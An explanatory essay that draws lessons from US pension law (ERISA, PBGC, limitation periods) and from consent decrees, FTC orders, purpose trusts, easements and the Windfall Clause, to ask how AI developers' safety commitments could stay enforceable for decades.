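Earlier plan failures had little political effect. *The Most Glorious Story of Failure in the Business* (Wooten, 2001) notes that the same company had ended the plan for its former Packard workers in 1958, and they got even less. That failure convinced the United Auto Workers that its members needed protection. By the early 1960s the union had drafted a proposal for pension insurance, so it already had a remedy to campaign for when the South Bend plant closed. Congress passed the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) in 1974, which was too late to help Studebaker's workers.

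### What ERISA requires

ERISA does not require employers to offer pensions, but it greatly restricts their ability to take back a pension they have promised. Its strictest rules apply to defined benefit plans, which promise a set monthly income for life.

Pensions must vest by a legal deadline, unlike share grants, which AI companies can schedule as they like. *Title 29—Labor* of the U.S. Code lets an employer with a traditional defined benefit plan choose between two vesting schedules. Workers either own their whole pension after five years of service, or own 20% after three years and another 20% each year until they own all of it after seven. If the employer later changes the schedule, it can't reduce the percentage anyone already owns, and workers with at least three years of service may keep the old schedule.

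Under the anti-cutback rule, an employer may stop workers from earning any more pension, but it may not amend the plan to reduce what they have already earned. If a worker has earned $1,000 a month by 2027, the employer can freeze her pension at $1,000 but cannot lower it to $900. It also cannot attach new conditions to what she has already earned. In *Central Laborers' Pension Fund v. Heinz* (2004), a retired construction worker was drawing an early pension while working as a supervisor, which his plan allowed. The plan then changed its rules to forbid supervisory work and stopped his payments. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this was an illegal cutback.

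Each year, employers must also put aside money for the pensions workers earn that year, plus an installment toward any shortfall. A 2006 law gave companies with their own plans seven years to make up a shortfall, and Congress extended this to 15 in 2021. If an employer misses more than $1 million of payments, the plan gains a claim on the employer's property, and PBGC can enforce that claim.

The people who run a plan must manage it prudently. If they do not, plan members, other managers and the Secretary of Labor can sue on the plan's behalf, according to a Justice Department brief to the Supreme Court.

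PBGC insures pensions that neither the plan nor the employer can pay. In 2026, an employer with its own plan pays a premium of $111 per member, plus $52 for every $1,000 of underfunding, with the underfunding charge capped at $751 per member. The Congressional Research Service's *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC)* (2026) puts the most PBGC will pay at $93,477 a year for someone who is 65 when such a plan fails in 2026. A PBGC study found that 84% of the people it paid under this program received everything they had earned. The rest lost an average of 24% of their benefits, and well-paid workers were the most likely to lose some. At US Airways, for example, 5,200 of the 5,800 pilots in the plan had their pensions cut.

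### What does a distant promise cost today?

A funding rule works only if someone can say how much money is enough. Actuaries calculate this by discounting, which converts a future payment into the sum that would grow to meet it:

present value = C/(1 + r)<sup>T</sup>

C is the future payment, r is the fund's expected annual return, and T is the number of years until the payment. The table shows how much an employer must set aside now to pay $1 billion in forty years, and what happens if the fund then earns only 2% a year.

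| Return the employer assumes | Money needed today | Value in 40 years if the fund earns 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $453 million | $1 billion |
| 5% | $142 million | $314 million |
| 7% | $67 million | $147 million |

An employer that assumes 5% can therefore report a fully funded plan while holding less than a third of the money it would need at 2%. The mistake may take decades to show, and by then the managers who chose the rate will have retired.

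Even small changes in the discount rate matter. Chief Investment Officer's *Falling Discount Rates Drive Milliman 100's Largest Funding Decline This Year* reports that the rate for the 100 largest American corporate plans fell from 6.47% to 6.20% in October 2026. The plans' investments gained 1.43% that month, more than expected, yet their combined surplus shrank by $19 billion. For a payment due in forty years, the same fall raises the money needed today by about 11%.

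A low assumed rate of return also requires employers to set aside more money. A fund that holds shares may well earn 5% a year over forty years, and an employer that has to assume 2% must set aside more than three times as much. But the pension is due whether or not the shares do well, so many economists favor a rate close to the return on safe bonds. That argument is even stronger for an AI safety fund, which would have no insurer like the PBGC.

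Legislators are also tempted by optimistic discount rates. In 2012 Congress let companies with their own pension plans use rates based on a 25-year average, which was well above market rates at the time. Companies could then contribute less to their plans, so they claimed smaller tax deductions. Congress used the extra tax revenue to help pay for roads.

### How long do members have to sue?

ERISA gives members less time to sue a careless plan manager than its other protections might suggest. The text in FindLaw's *29 U.S.C. § 1113* sets two limits, and the claim ends at whichever comes first:

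- six years from the last act that formed part of the breach or, if the manager failed to act, from the last date on which they could have put it right
- three years from the day the claimant had "actual knowledge" of the breach

If a manager makes a reckless investment in 2027, a member who learns of it in 2028 has until 2031 to sue. A member who learns of it in 2032 has until 2033, and one who learns of it in 2034 is too late. The six-year limit therefore works much like a statute of repose. But if there was fraud or concealment, the claimant has six years from discovering the breach.

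Congress gave people suing over the ending of a company's own pension plan six years from when the claim arose, or three years from when they knew or should have known of it, whichever is later, according to the text published by J. J. Keller, a compliance firm. If the wrong occurred in 2027 and the claimant could not have discovered it until 2034, they would have until 2037 to sue. Had the statute said "earlier" instead of "later", their deadline would have been 2033, before they could have discovered the wrong.

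*Tibble v. Edison* (2015) softened the six-year limit. Employees of a California power company sued in 2007 because their retirement plan had bought expensive retail versions of mutual funds when nearly identical, cheaper ones were available. The plan had added some of these funds in 1999, so the lower courts held that claims over them were too late. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that a manager has a continuing duty to monitor a plan's investments and remove bad ones, separate from the duty to choose them well. Employees could therefore sue over a failure to monitor in the previous six years, however long ago the plan had bought the fund. The Court did not decide how much monitoring the duty requires.

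A similar duty would suit AI models that developers host for years. Under it, a developer that released a model in 2027 and ignored a known weakness in 2038 would commit a new breach in 2038, after the EU directive's usual ten-year cut-off.

The Supreme Court considered the three-year limit in *Intel Corporation Investment Policy Committee v. Sulyma* (2020). Christopher Sulyma, a former Intel engineer, complained that his retirement plans had put too much money into hedge funds and private equity. Intel had disclosed those investments in mailings and on websites from 2010, and he sued five years later. He had visited some of the web pages but said he had never read the relevant material, according to Carlton Fields' *Intel’s Intel Doesn’t Prove Actual Knowledge*. The Court ruled unanimously that sending someone information does not by itself give them actual knowledge of it. An employer can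 still prove knowledge with other evidence, such as records that someone opened a document or signs that they deliberately avoided reading it.

This test is much more favorable to claimants than the inquiry notice standard that defeated Musk's claims. If contract law used it, an entry in an AI developer's changelog would not start the three-year period for customers who never saw the entry. Companies would get less legal benefit from publishing their changes, but they would have more reason to make sure customers read and understood them.

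Members who sue in time can still lack standing. In *Thole v. U.S. Bank* (2020), two retirees accused their bank's pension managers of losing about $750 million through bad investments. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they could not sue in federal court, because the plan had paid their pensions in full and would owe them the same amount whether they won or lost. The employees in *Tibble* and *Sulyma* did not have this problem because they had individual accounts, which shrink when investments do badly. Retirees with a fixed pension must generally rely on the Secretary of Labor or someone else to act before the money runs out, much as the public relies on an attorney general to enforce SB 53.

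### When an employer leaves a shared plan

Truck drivers, builders and miners often belong to multi-employer plans, to which many companies in the same industry contribute. A worker can move between these companies and keep earning the same pension. But if a company closes, the remaining ones must pay for its former workers' pensions, which gives each company a reason to leave before the others do.

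Since 1980, a company that leaves an underfunded plan has generally had to pay its share of the shortfall. It pays in yearly installments based on its past contributions, and the U.S. Code caps these at 20. Suppose a company's share is $50 million and its installment is $2 million. Even without interest, it would need 25 years to pay in full, but it can stop after 20 and leave the other employers to cover the remaining $10 million. The cap doesn't apply if nearly all the employers leave together, since few, if any, would remain to cover the rest.

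A company's debt to its pension plans can survive bankruptcy proceedings and even a government rescue of the plans, though a bankrupt company may be unable to pay it. The trucking company Yellow, which closed in 2023, argued that federal aid to its pension plans had reduced what it owed them. The courts disagreed, and the Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal, which left Yellow owing billions of dollars, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Review Yellow Corp. Ch. 11 Pension Liabilities*.

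### The insurance fund that nearly ran out

PBGC insures multi-employer plans through a separate fund, with much weaker coverage. A worker with 30 years of service can receive at most $12,870 a year, less than a seventh of the maximum for single-employer plans. Congress last changed the formula in 2000 and did not link it to inflation, so rising prices have since cut the guarantee's value by nearly half. The premium, $40 per member in 2026, is the same for a healthy plan as for one about to fail.

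At the end of fiscal 2020, this fund held $3.1 billion and owed $66.9 billion, mostly because several very large plans were heading for insolvency. PBGC expected the money to run out in about 2026. Under ERISA, the United States is not liable for PBGC's debts, so retirees had no legal claim on the Treasury.

Congress had already weakened the anti-cutback rule for these plans. Once a multi-employer plan is insolvent, it must suspend benefits it cannot pay, despite the usual legal protections. In 2014 Congress also let some failing plans cut pensions before becoming insolvent, even pensions people were already drawing. The Treasury approved cuts at several plans but in 2016 rejected those proposed by the Central States fund, whose members are mostly truck drivers.

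The American Rescue Plan Act of March 2021 let failing plans apply for grants, called special financial assistance, large enough to pay full benefits through 2051. Plans did not have to repay the money, and those that had cut pensions had to restore them. This was the first taxpayer money PBGC had received, according to its Office of Inspector General.

By May 15, 2026, PBGC had approved about $77.9 billion for 161 plans with 1.8 million members, or roughly $43,000 per member. Nearly half of the money went to Central States. By October, the number of plans had reached 173, according to the Education & Workforce Committee Democrats' *Congressional Democrats Saved More Than 1,837,500 Pensions, Protected Nearly 11,000 Businesses* (2026). The rescue has its own end dates, most of which are in PBGC's *FY 2025 Annual Performance Report*.

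| Date | What ends |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2025 | First applications |
| December 31, 2026 | Revised applications |
| September 30, 2030 | PBGC's power to spend the money |
| 2051 | The period that the grants are meant to cover |

These deadlines matter to plans still waiting. Law360's *PBGC Accused Of Mismanaging Pension Bailout Program* reports that 22 already-terminated plans accuse PBGC of leaving them on an indefinite waiting list for $450 million.

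A truck driver who is 30 in 2026 will turn 65 in 2061, ten years after the grants are meant to run out. PBGC's insurance fund will probably still be solvent then. It lasts beyond 2064 in 67% of the agency's 500 simulations, although in the worst one it is empty by 2039.

Two senior Republicans on the House committee that handles pensions called the rescue an "ill-conceived taxpayer-funded bailout". They had a point about fairness, because most American taxpayers have no such pension, and employers that expect a rescue have less reason to fund their plans. Supporters, including unions and the US Chamber of Commerce, answered that retirees had done the work decades earlier and could not go back and save more. That is a strong reason to pay the retirees, but it does not excuse Congress for waiting until the fund was nearly empty. The pensions had vesting, funding rules, trustees and federal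 insurance behind them, but they still depended on the act, which the Senate passed by 50 votes to 49.

### Could an AI safety commitment work like a pension?

Pension law is good at protecting debts that someone can list and price. Most AI safety commitments are not debts of that kind.

| | Pension | Typical AI safety commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Who is owed | Members whose names and years of service are on file | Anyone whom a model might harm, including people not yet born |
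| How much | A sum from a formula in the plan | Unknown, and possibly more than any company could pay |
| When it falls due | Every month from retirement | Perhaps never, or all at once |
| Who notices a breach | A retiree whose payment is late | Often nobody outside the company |

The anti-cutback rule protects what workers have already earned and lets the employer change everything else. Anthropic's old commitment to pause was almost entirely about models it had not yet built, so nobody had earned anything under it that such a rule could protect. The rule would better fit a promise about an existing model. If a developer released a model on the promise that it would guard the weights to a stated standard, a similar rule could let the developer lower the standard for later models but not for that one.

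The funding rules would also suit a few safety duties. If guarding that model costs $10 million a year for 30 years, the developer needs about $224 million today at a 2% discount rate, or $154 million at 5%. Keeping records and paying for outside tests are just as easy to price. But if the duty is to compensate victims of a catastrophe, nobody knows what cost to assume, and an error in that cost could be far larger than any error in the discount rate.

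In 2021, timing helped pensions more than their legal protections did. PBGC's multi-employer fund was in deficit every year from 2003 to 2020, but it could keep paying because pensions fall due gradually, which gave Congress 18 years to respond. A fund for AI disasters might owe most of its money within a year of the first serious accident.

Pensioners are also unusually good at defending their claims. They know they are owed money, they vote, and many have a union. When the car-parts maker Delphi's pension plans failed in 2009, General Motors had agreed to make up the losses of most hourly workers, whose unions had bargained for it. Thousands of salaried workers had no such agreement and campaigned for years. In June 2026, the White House asked Congress for $1 billion to restore their pensions, according to PLANSPONSOR's *White House Seeks $1B to Restore Delphi Pensions*. People whom an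 AI system may injure in 2039 cannot organize in 2027, because they do not know they will be injured. Some existing group would have to speak for them, as the auto workers' union did for members whose plans had not yet failed.

Strict protection may also discourage employers from making promises. The share of private-sector workers in a defined benefit plan run by their own employer fell from about 27% in 1975 to about 5% in 2023, according to *Retirement Plans*, a November 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office. ERISA was not the only cause, and perhaps not the main one, since unions also declined and people lived longer. Still, many employers switched to individual accounts, which leave workers with the risk. If a law made every published safety promise permanent, AI developers could respond in the same way by publishing fewer and vaguer ones. Pension law doesn't prevent this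 response, because it leaves employers free to promise nothing. A law on AI safety would have to require the most important commitments as well as protect them.

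## Which designs would keep a safety commitment enforceable for decades?

No single legal device would keep a safety commitment enforceable for thirty years. The most durable arrangement would probably combine a contract that an independent trust can enforce, certificates that executives sign every year, and a law that still applies if the developer goes bankrupt.

A design has to do well on five tests:

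- Does the claim stay alive until someone discovers the breach?
- Does somebody keep the right to sue?
- Does the duty survive elections, takeovers and new management?
- Is there money to carry out the duty or pay for the harm?
- Can people update the duty as they learn more about safety?

A design that fails one test can be worthless even if it passes the others. For example, a 20-year right to sue is no use if the only organization that holds it closes after three years.

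### Giving claimants more time

A developer can give people longer to sue over its safety commitment by choosing Delaware law to govern it. Delaware normally allows three years to sue on a contract. But since August 2014, section 8106(c) of the Delaware Code's *Personal Actions* has let parties to a written contract involving at least $100,000 set their own period of up to 20 years. A 20-year period would start when the claim accrues, so a breach in year 25 could support a lawsuit until year 45. Before then, parties could get 20 years only by following the technical rules for a contract "under seal", according to the synopsis of the Delaware General Assembly's *DE HB363*.

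The agreed period can depend on events rather than a fixed number of years. In *Bear Stearns Mortgage Funding Trust v. EMC Mortgage* (2015), the claimant sued almost six years after the deal closed, as Gibbons Law Alert reports. The contract postponed any claim until someone discovered the breach and EMC refused to fix it. The court accepted this as a period the parties had specified, up to the 20-year maximum, according to the law firm Morris Nichols. Similar wording in an AI contract could protect a customer who learns of a secret breach 15 years after it happened.

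Two details could still defeat the claim. A bare promise to test models might not "involve" $100,000, so the contract should set a payment for each breach. That payment must be a reasonable estimate of the loss, because courts refuse to enforce penalties. For claims that arise outside the state, Delaware also applies the shorter of its own time limit and that of the place where the claim arose. This rule does not apply to a claimant who was a Delaware resident when the claim arose, so it would be safer for a Delaware trust or company to hold the right to sue.

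California's rule is much stricter. Under *California Code of Civil Procedure Section 360.5*, a company can waive the time limit in a signed document, but an advance waiver lasts at most four years beyond the ordinary deadline. The company can renew the waiver for four years at a time, but a company that has secretly broken its promise has good reason to refuse. A commentary quoted in *Don Johnson Productions, Inc. v. Rysher Entertainment*, a 2012 case about a television series, suggests that the limit was meant to avoid "perpetual contracts".

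Yearly certificates can create new claims in either state. Each January, an executive would sign a statement that the company had kept the safeguard all year, and the contract would make every false statement a separate breach. A developer that secretly dropped the safeguard in 2032 would commit a new breach with each false certificate, much as Canon did with each bill. The company could stop issuing certificates, but outsiders would notice a missing certificate far sooner than a missing safety test.

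A legislature could also require the certificates and punish executives who lie in them. Since 2002, chief executives of listed American companies have had to certify their companies' financial reports, and one who willfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years.

### Court decrees and FTC orders

More time to sue does not help if the duty has ended. A statute can prevent the duty from expiring by using a review clause, like the FRONTIER Act's, instead of an expiry date. The clause should keep the old rule in force until the reviewer publishes a replacement and explains why the new rule protects the public at least as well. Otherwise an official could suspend a rule and leave the review unfinished.

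A consent decree is a settlement that a judge adopts as a court order. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection and competition law. The federal court orders it obtains normally have no end date, according to Bloomberg Law's *The FTC’s 20-Year-Consent-Order Policy Is Burdensome and Unfair* (2026), an article by lawyers who defend companies. A decree usually requires a lawsuit first, so it suits a developer that authorities have already accused of wrongdoing. California's case against OpenAI could end in a consent decree.

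Judges can loosen a decree when circumstances change. In 1979, officials in Suffolk County, Massachusetts, agreed to a decree that promised one inmate per cell in a new jail. The number of inmates then grew faster than expected, and the sheriff asked to put two in some cells. In *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), the US Supreme Court held that a judge may modify such a decree if circumstances have changed significantly and the revision suits the change. But a party normally cannot rely on a change it anticipated when it agreed to the decree. Under that test, a developer that agreed in 2027 to a decree with a duty to pause would find it hard to escape that duty in 2030 by citing competition, because it knew about its rivals when it signed.

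Decrees are weaker when the government no longer wants them. From the late 1940s, decrees restricted how the big Hollywood studios could own theaters and sell films to them. The decrees lasted more than 70 years, until a judge ended them in 2020 at the Justice Department's request.

The FTC can also settle a case with its own administrative order. These orders now normally last 20 years, and MLex (2026) lists Google, Meta, Snap, Uber and X among the technology companies under one. Before 1995 they had no time limit, but the FTC's *Duration of Existing Competition and Consumer Protection Orders* (1995) ended old orders automatically after 20 years unless someone had alleged a violation.

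An AI safety law could restart the time limit on a company's obligations whenever a federal complaint alleges a violation, as FTC orders do. Under the standard wording in the FTC's *NextMed Complaint*, an order ends 20 years after the FTC issued it or 20 years after the latest such complaint, whichever is later. A company is therefore released only after 20 years without a complaint. Twitter, for example, accepted an order in 2011 that would have ended in 2031. It then used phone numbers that people had given for security to target advertisements, and in 2022 it accepted a new order that runs to 2042.

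These orders do poorly on the political test, however. In May 2026, Twitter's successor, X, asked the FTC to cancel the 2022 order, saying its terms were "imposed on a company that no longer exists" (quoted in MediaPost's *Musk To FTC*, 2026). X also argued that ending or changing the order was critical to American leadership in AI, according to the FTC (2026). A letter from Senator Markey's office pointed out that Musk bought the company five months after the order was issued, so he knew about it. Budington (2026), in *X’s FTC Petition to Waive Privacy Violation Order Should be Rejected*, objected that a company should not escape its duties by changing its name. If the FTC accepted X's argument, an AI developer could try to get out of an order by selling itself.

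The FTC has already set aside its order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, without receiving a request to do so. The law firm Hogan Lovells says the agency has reopened decisions on its own initiative only a handful of times in 25 years, and nearly always to modify them. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had told the agency to seek changes to any order that unduly burdened AI innovation, according to Mondaq. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can fire FTC commissioners, as Masnick and Bode describe. A future president who cared more about AI safety could use the same power to make orders tougher, but no order would be secure for 20 years.

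The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also told MLex that he doubted the agency needed a standard 20-year term for its orders. He thinks a legitimate business that commits a minor violation rarely needs supervision for that long, and he may be right about ordinary consumer cases. For AI harms that take decades to appear, Congress should set the term by statute. TechFreedom, a think tank that favors light regulation, wants the FTC to adopt rules on order length that would remain stable from one administration to the next.

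### Who could enforce a promise for thirty years?

Citizen suits make enforcement less dependent on a single official. Under the Clean Water Act, a citizen can sue a company that is breaking its pollution permit after giving 60 days' notice, unless the government is already pursuing the case. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), neighbors had stopped swimming and fishing in a South Carolina river because a plant upstream had repeatedly exceeded its mercury limit. The US Supreme Court accepted this as an injury, even though nobody had proved that the mercury harmed the river.

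A person who fears an AI-assisted attack has no obvious equivalent of the river, a place they can show they have stopped visiting, so a federal court would probably dismiss the case. States could allow such suits in their own courts instead. Under California's Proposition 65, anyone can sue a business that fails to warn people about certain toxic chemicals, and keep a quarter of any penalty. To limit weak claims, a similar AI law could require plaintiffs to show some evidence of a breach before suing and give the attorney general time to take over the case.

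The wording of the law also affects whether citizens can sue over past violations. In *Gwaltney v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987), the Supreme Court held that citizens cannot use the Clean Water Act to sue over violations that have entirely stopped. Under an AI law with the same wording, a developer could skip one test, release the model and be safe from citizens' suits once it complied again. Legislators or voters could also repeal the right to sue, as California's voters partly did in 2004.

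A contract can name who may enforce it, which avoids the problem the residents of East Los Angeles faced when they tried to enforce a government contract. Naming more than one enforcer is sensible because organizations close, merge and lose interest. For example, a developer might give a university and a patients' group an express right to sue, and let either choose a replacement if the other shut down.

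A purpose trust is better suited to a very long promise. An ordinary private trust benefits particular people, who can sue if the trustees misbehave. A purpose trust pursues a goal instead, and its founding document normally names someone to enforce it. Many states let such trusts last only 21 years unless they are charitable, but Delaware sets no limit. In 2022, Patagonia's founder and his family put all of the clothing company's voting shares into a purpose trust intended to protect its environmental mission.

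Trustees can still be slow, friendly with management or absent, as shown by the seats that were empty before Anthropic's Trust filled them. The trust document could require a waiting period before trustees take jobs at the company and set a deadline for filling each vacancy. If the deadline passed, an outside body would choose the new trustee.

Special shares can give a trust power inside the company, such as the right to veto a sale. OpenAI's Class N shares show the danger of letting the holder give up that power on its own, so the company's charter should require a second body to consent before the trust can do so.

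Delaware law used to make some of these vetoes risky. In *Wagner v. BRP Group* (Delaware Courts, 2024), a judge struck down a contract that required the founder's approval for major decisions about senior officers, because state law gives such decisions to the board. Section 122(18), added in 2024, lets a company make governance contracts with current or prospective stockholders, as the law firm Willkie (2025) explains. A safety trust should therefore own at least one share. But such a contract is unenforceable where it conflicts with the company's charter, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery (2024), so the charter should also contain the committee's powers.

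### How well do "perpetual" promises about land hold up?

Conservation easements provide some of the best evidence on private promises meant to last forever. A landowner gives or sells a nonprofit land trust the right to prevent certain uses of the land, such as building houses. The restriction stays with the land, so it binds later owners who never agreed to it.

*Land trust defense and enforcement of conserved areas* (Rissman and Butsic, 2010) surveyed 205 American land trusts about their easements and the land they owned outright.

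| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Land trusts that had faced a legal challenge or violation | 97 of 205 (47%) |
| Of those, land trusts that might have taken further legal action with more money | 26 of 97 (27%) |
| Major disputes, each costing over $5,000 | 43, at an average of $37,700 |
| Major easement disputes involving a later owner | 16 of 25 |
| Average time from protecting the land to learning of a major problem | 7 years |

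The 47% figure counts organizations, many of which hold dozens of easements. Major disputes were much rarer per property, at about one for every 279 easements. Land trusts reported winning 14 disputes, settling 21 and losing only one. But the survey could count only violations that somebody noticed, so a land trust that never inspects its land would report very few.

The main weaknesses were a lack of money and staff. About 64% of the land trusts had no endowment for looking after their land, and 37% relied entirely on volunteers. One employee told Rissman and Butsic that "often non-enforcement is the answer you come up with". Kazer, Rissman and colleagues (2022) similarly found in *Managing Landowner Succession on Conservation Easements* that new owners are legally bound, but many land trusts have so much land and so few staff that they depend on owners to comply voluntarily. An AI safety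 trust would face a richer opponent and need more expensive experts, so it should have its own money from the start.

The easement disputes also show why an enforcer should not be easy to replace. One wealthy landowner wanted changes that a land trust resisted, and the easement eventually went to an organization the landowner thought more lenient. A neighboring owner heard about this and asked for a transfer too, but the land trust refused. An AI developer under pressure from a strict safety trust would have the same reason to look for a more lenient one.

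Some governments keep a right to enforce an easement if the land trust fails to act. Land trusts have also set up their own insurer for legal costs, so one expensive case doesn't ruin a small organization. Both ideas would work for AI safety commitments.

A public register of AI safety commitments would be useful, but a missed renewal should lead to a warning and never end the duty. Property law shows the danger of letting a missed filing end a right. About 20 states have marketable title acts, which clear away old claims so that buyers don't have to search a century of records. These acts can extinguish an old interest, often after 30 or 40 years, unless its holder files a fresh notice or a later deed mentions it. Some exempt conservation easements, but under the others even a well-funded land trust can lose an easement through a paperwork mistake.

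### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed a long-term promise designed for AI developers. A company would sign a binding contract to give away part of its profits if AI made it richer than any company in history. Each payment would depend on the company's profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. An earlier paper of the same name (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) suggested rates for these payments.

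| Profits as a share of gross world product | Part of the profits in this band that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | None |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Over 10% | 50% |

If a company earned $5 trillion in 2060, in a world economy of $268 trillion, it would owe about $488 billion for that year. Signing early costs little because the payment is unlikely and distant. At the 10% discount rate in the 2019 paper, a dollar owed in 2060 was worth about two cents when the paper appeared. By 2060, however, the company could save that $488 billion by getting out of the commitment.

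O'Keefe and colleagues considered several ways a company might try to escape the contract. It could move its profits to a subsidiary, so the contract should bind the parent and count all its subsidiaries' earnings. It could pay the money to shareholders first, but Delaware law limits dividends to what remains after the company's debts. It could sell its AI to a company that had not signed, but the sale price would count as profit. These answers are good in theory, but the 2020 report also warned that a company this rich might bribe or threaten officials, and that the rule of law might not survive such a concentration of power.

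A time limit would help protect the Windfall Clause. Shareholders might argue that the directors had no right to promise away so much money, but in Delaware they would generally have only three years from the signing to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues rely on *Kahn v. Seaboard*, in which a shareholder sued in 1990 over a ten-year contract to charter ships that the company had signed in 1986. The court held that the only wrong was the decision to sign, so later payments did not restart the three-year period. Challenges to the Windfall Clause would therefore expire long before the company owed anything large. The ruling also shows why a yearly safety certificate must contain a new statement of fact, since a company that continues under an old contract may not be committing a new wrong.

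The report also borrows an idea from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne for policing whoever distributes the money. Manne proposed that a charity's charter should give an outside party, called a "contract plaintiff", the right to monitor and sue the charity's managers. This would reduce the public's reliance on a busy attorney general, and an AI safety trust could use it too.

The clause does well on the first two tests because each missed payment would be a new breach, and the organization due to receive the money would have a strong reason to sue. But it is a promise to share profits and would not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Calculating a profit is also far easier than deciding whether a model is safe enough.

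The table applies the five tests to the main designs.

| Design | Time to sue | Enforcer | Political and corporate change | Money | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware contract with a purpose trust | Up to 20 years from each breach | The trust | Survives elections, but bankruptcy can end it | Only if the trust has a fund | As the contract allows |
| Court decree | While the decree lasts | Usually the government | A judge must approve changes | None set aside | A judge can revise it |
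| FTC order | Usually five years from each violation, for fines | The federal government | New commissioners can cancel it | None set aside | The FTC can revise it |
| Federal law with citizen suits | Usually five years from each violation | Citizens and the government | Congress can repeal it | Only if the law requires financial assurance | An agency can revise methods |
| Windfall Clause | A new claim for each missed payment | The organization due the money | Covers subsidiaries and sales | Pays only after enormous profits | An outside body could revise it |

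### Can a promise survive three failures?

Suppose a developer wants its promise to keep an independent safety committee to last for decades. In January 2027, it signs a contract with a Delaware purpose trust on these terms:

1. The trust holds a special share and appoints a five-member committee with no financial interest in the company.
2. The company gives the committee every safety test result at least 30 days before a release, and does not release a model that the committee has halted.
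3. Each January, the chief executive certifies that the company has complied. Each false certificate is a separate breach, with an agreed payment.
4. The trust can sue within 20 years of any breach, and the company keeps its test records for as long. If the trust does nothing for 90 days after learning of a breach, a named university can sue.
5. The company cannot merge, or sell its models, unless the other company accepts the same terms.
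6. The company puts $25 million into a separate fund, which the committee can use only if the company stops paying its costs.
7. The committee can change the testing methods. Any change to its power to halt releases needs the consent of the trust and the university after six months' public notice.

**A quiet breach in year 5.** In March 2032, the chief executive tells staff to leave the most worrying results out of the committee's files. An engineer reveals this to the trust in June 2041. The discovery rule might help the trust, but it would lead to arguments over what the trust should have suspected. Leaving that rule aside, the trust's deadline depends on the contract.

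| Terms of the contract | Last month to sue over the 2032 breach |
|---|---|
| Delaware law, no agreed period | March 2035 |
| California law, no waiver | March 2036 |
| California law, with an advance waiver | March 2040 |
| Delaware law, with the agreed 20 years | March 2052 |

The original claim survives only because the parties agreed to a 20-year limit. If the chief executive kept signing false certificates, the trust could also sue in June 2041 over those from January 2039, 2040 and 2041, even under Delaware's ordinary three-year limit. A judge could order the company to hand over the missing results, and the committee could then halt the next release. But the trust still needed an engineer to speak up, which took nine years. The promise would be stronger if the committee could interview staff privately and repeat some of the tests itself.

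**A merger in year 15.** In 2042, a larger company that never signed the promise wants to buy the developer. Under Delaware law, the company that survives a merger takes on the duties of both, so the contract continues. The special share is more vulnerable because a merger can turn it into cash. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), preferred shareholders could vote on a merger that would have eliminated their rights because their charter covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". In an earlier case, shareholders whose charter lacked those words had no vote. The developer's charter should therefore include that phrase.

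The buyer could also leave the old company in place and do all its new research elsewhere, so that the committee kept its full powers over a company that no longer released anything. Term 5 should therefore cover every advanced model that the buyer develops, or at least those based on the developer's models or built by its former staff. Some buyers would refuse this term, which would lower the price the developer's shareholders could get. A developer that accepts a lower price makes its promise more credible.

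If the developer goes bankrupt in year 30 (2057), bankruptcy law would usually let it abandon a contract that it has not finished performing. The trust would then receive only a claim for damages, probably worth a few cents on the dollar. A judge could also let the developer sell its models free of the trust's contract rights, perhaps to the bidder least interested in safety.

The committee would still have money. If the $25 million grew by 2% a year above inflation, it would be worth about $45 million after 30 years, enough to cover costs of $5 million a year for another ten years. The company's creditors cannot take the fund, provided it is a genuine trust. But if the committee had no right to halt a release, it could only publish warnings.

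A statute could fill this gap because bankruptcy does not free a company from most safety laws. In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey* (1986), a bankrupt company had left oil contaminated with PCBs at a site in New York, and the official managing its property tried to abandon the site. The US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that he could not abandon it in violation of a state law meant to protect public health or safety from identified hazards. A law requiring anyone who ran or sold an advanced model to have an independent committee with power to halt its release would bind both the bankrupt developer and the buyer. Without such a law, the promise would probably survive the first two failures but not the third.

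### Could a lasting duty lock in a mistake?

A long-lasting duty can force people to keep doing something useless or harmful. From 1975, California effectively required the foam in furniture to resist a small open flame for 12 seconds. Manufacturers passed the test by adding flame-retardant chemicals. Scientists later linked some of these chemicals to health problems and found little evidence that the treated foam made furniture much safer in real fires. The state did not replace the test until 2013. Conservation easements raise a similar worry. The Lincoln Institute of Land Policy's *Private Conservation Easements* (2009) generally supports them but questions how communities can adapt protected land to new needs.

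The risk is greater for AI because knowledge changes faster. A 2023 contract that required a particular test of biological knowledge would already be out of date, since Anthropic's models now pass the quick tests the company once relied on. A mandatory safeguard could also divert staff from a better one, and a careful company bound by a bad rule might fall behind a careless competitor.

The usual reply is to keep the purpose of the duty fixed and let experts revise the methods. In the furniture case, California could have kept the aim of preventing deaths from fires and changed the test decades earlier. The example contract takes this approach by letting the committee replace a test but not give up its power to halt releases.

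A sensible committee would probably have agreed to Anthropic's longer interval between evaluations. It could have asked for evidence before letting the company exclude sophisticated insiders from its security standard, and might have refused that change. Replacing the commitment to pause would have been a change of purpose, so it would have needed outside consent.

The reply is weakest in that last case. If Anthropic was right that pausing alone lets careless developers set the pace, a fixed duty to pause might have made the world more dangerous, and changing the testing method would not have solved the problem. A permanent power to halt releases is more flexible than a permanent duty to halt them, because the committee could hear Anthropic's argument, compare the risk of releasing a model with the risk of falling behind, and allow the release.

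With this flexibility, much depends on the committee's judgment. A purpose as vague as OpenAI's mission would hardly restrain the committee. But courts can enforce a narrow purpose long after it has stopped making sense. In 1975, Beryl Buck left about $10 million in oil stock for charity in Marin County, one of California's richest counties. The stock later grew to be worth more than $300 million, and the foundation in charge asked to spend some of the money in poorer places nearby. In 1986 a judge refused because the money could still be spent in Marin.

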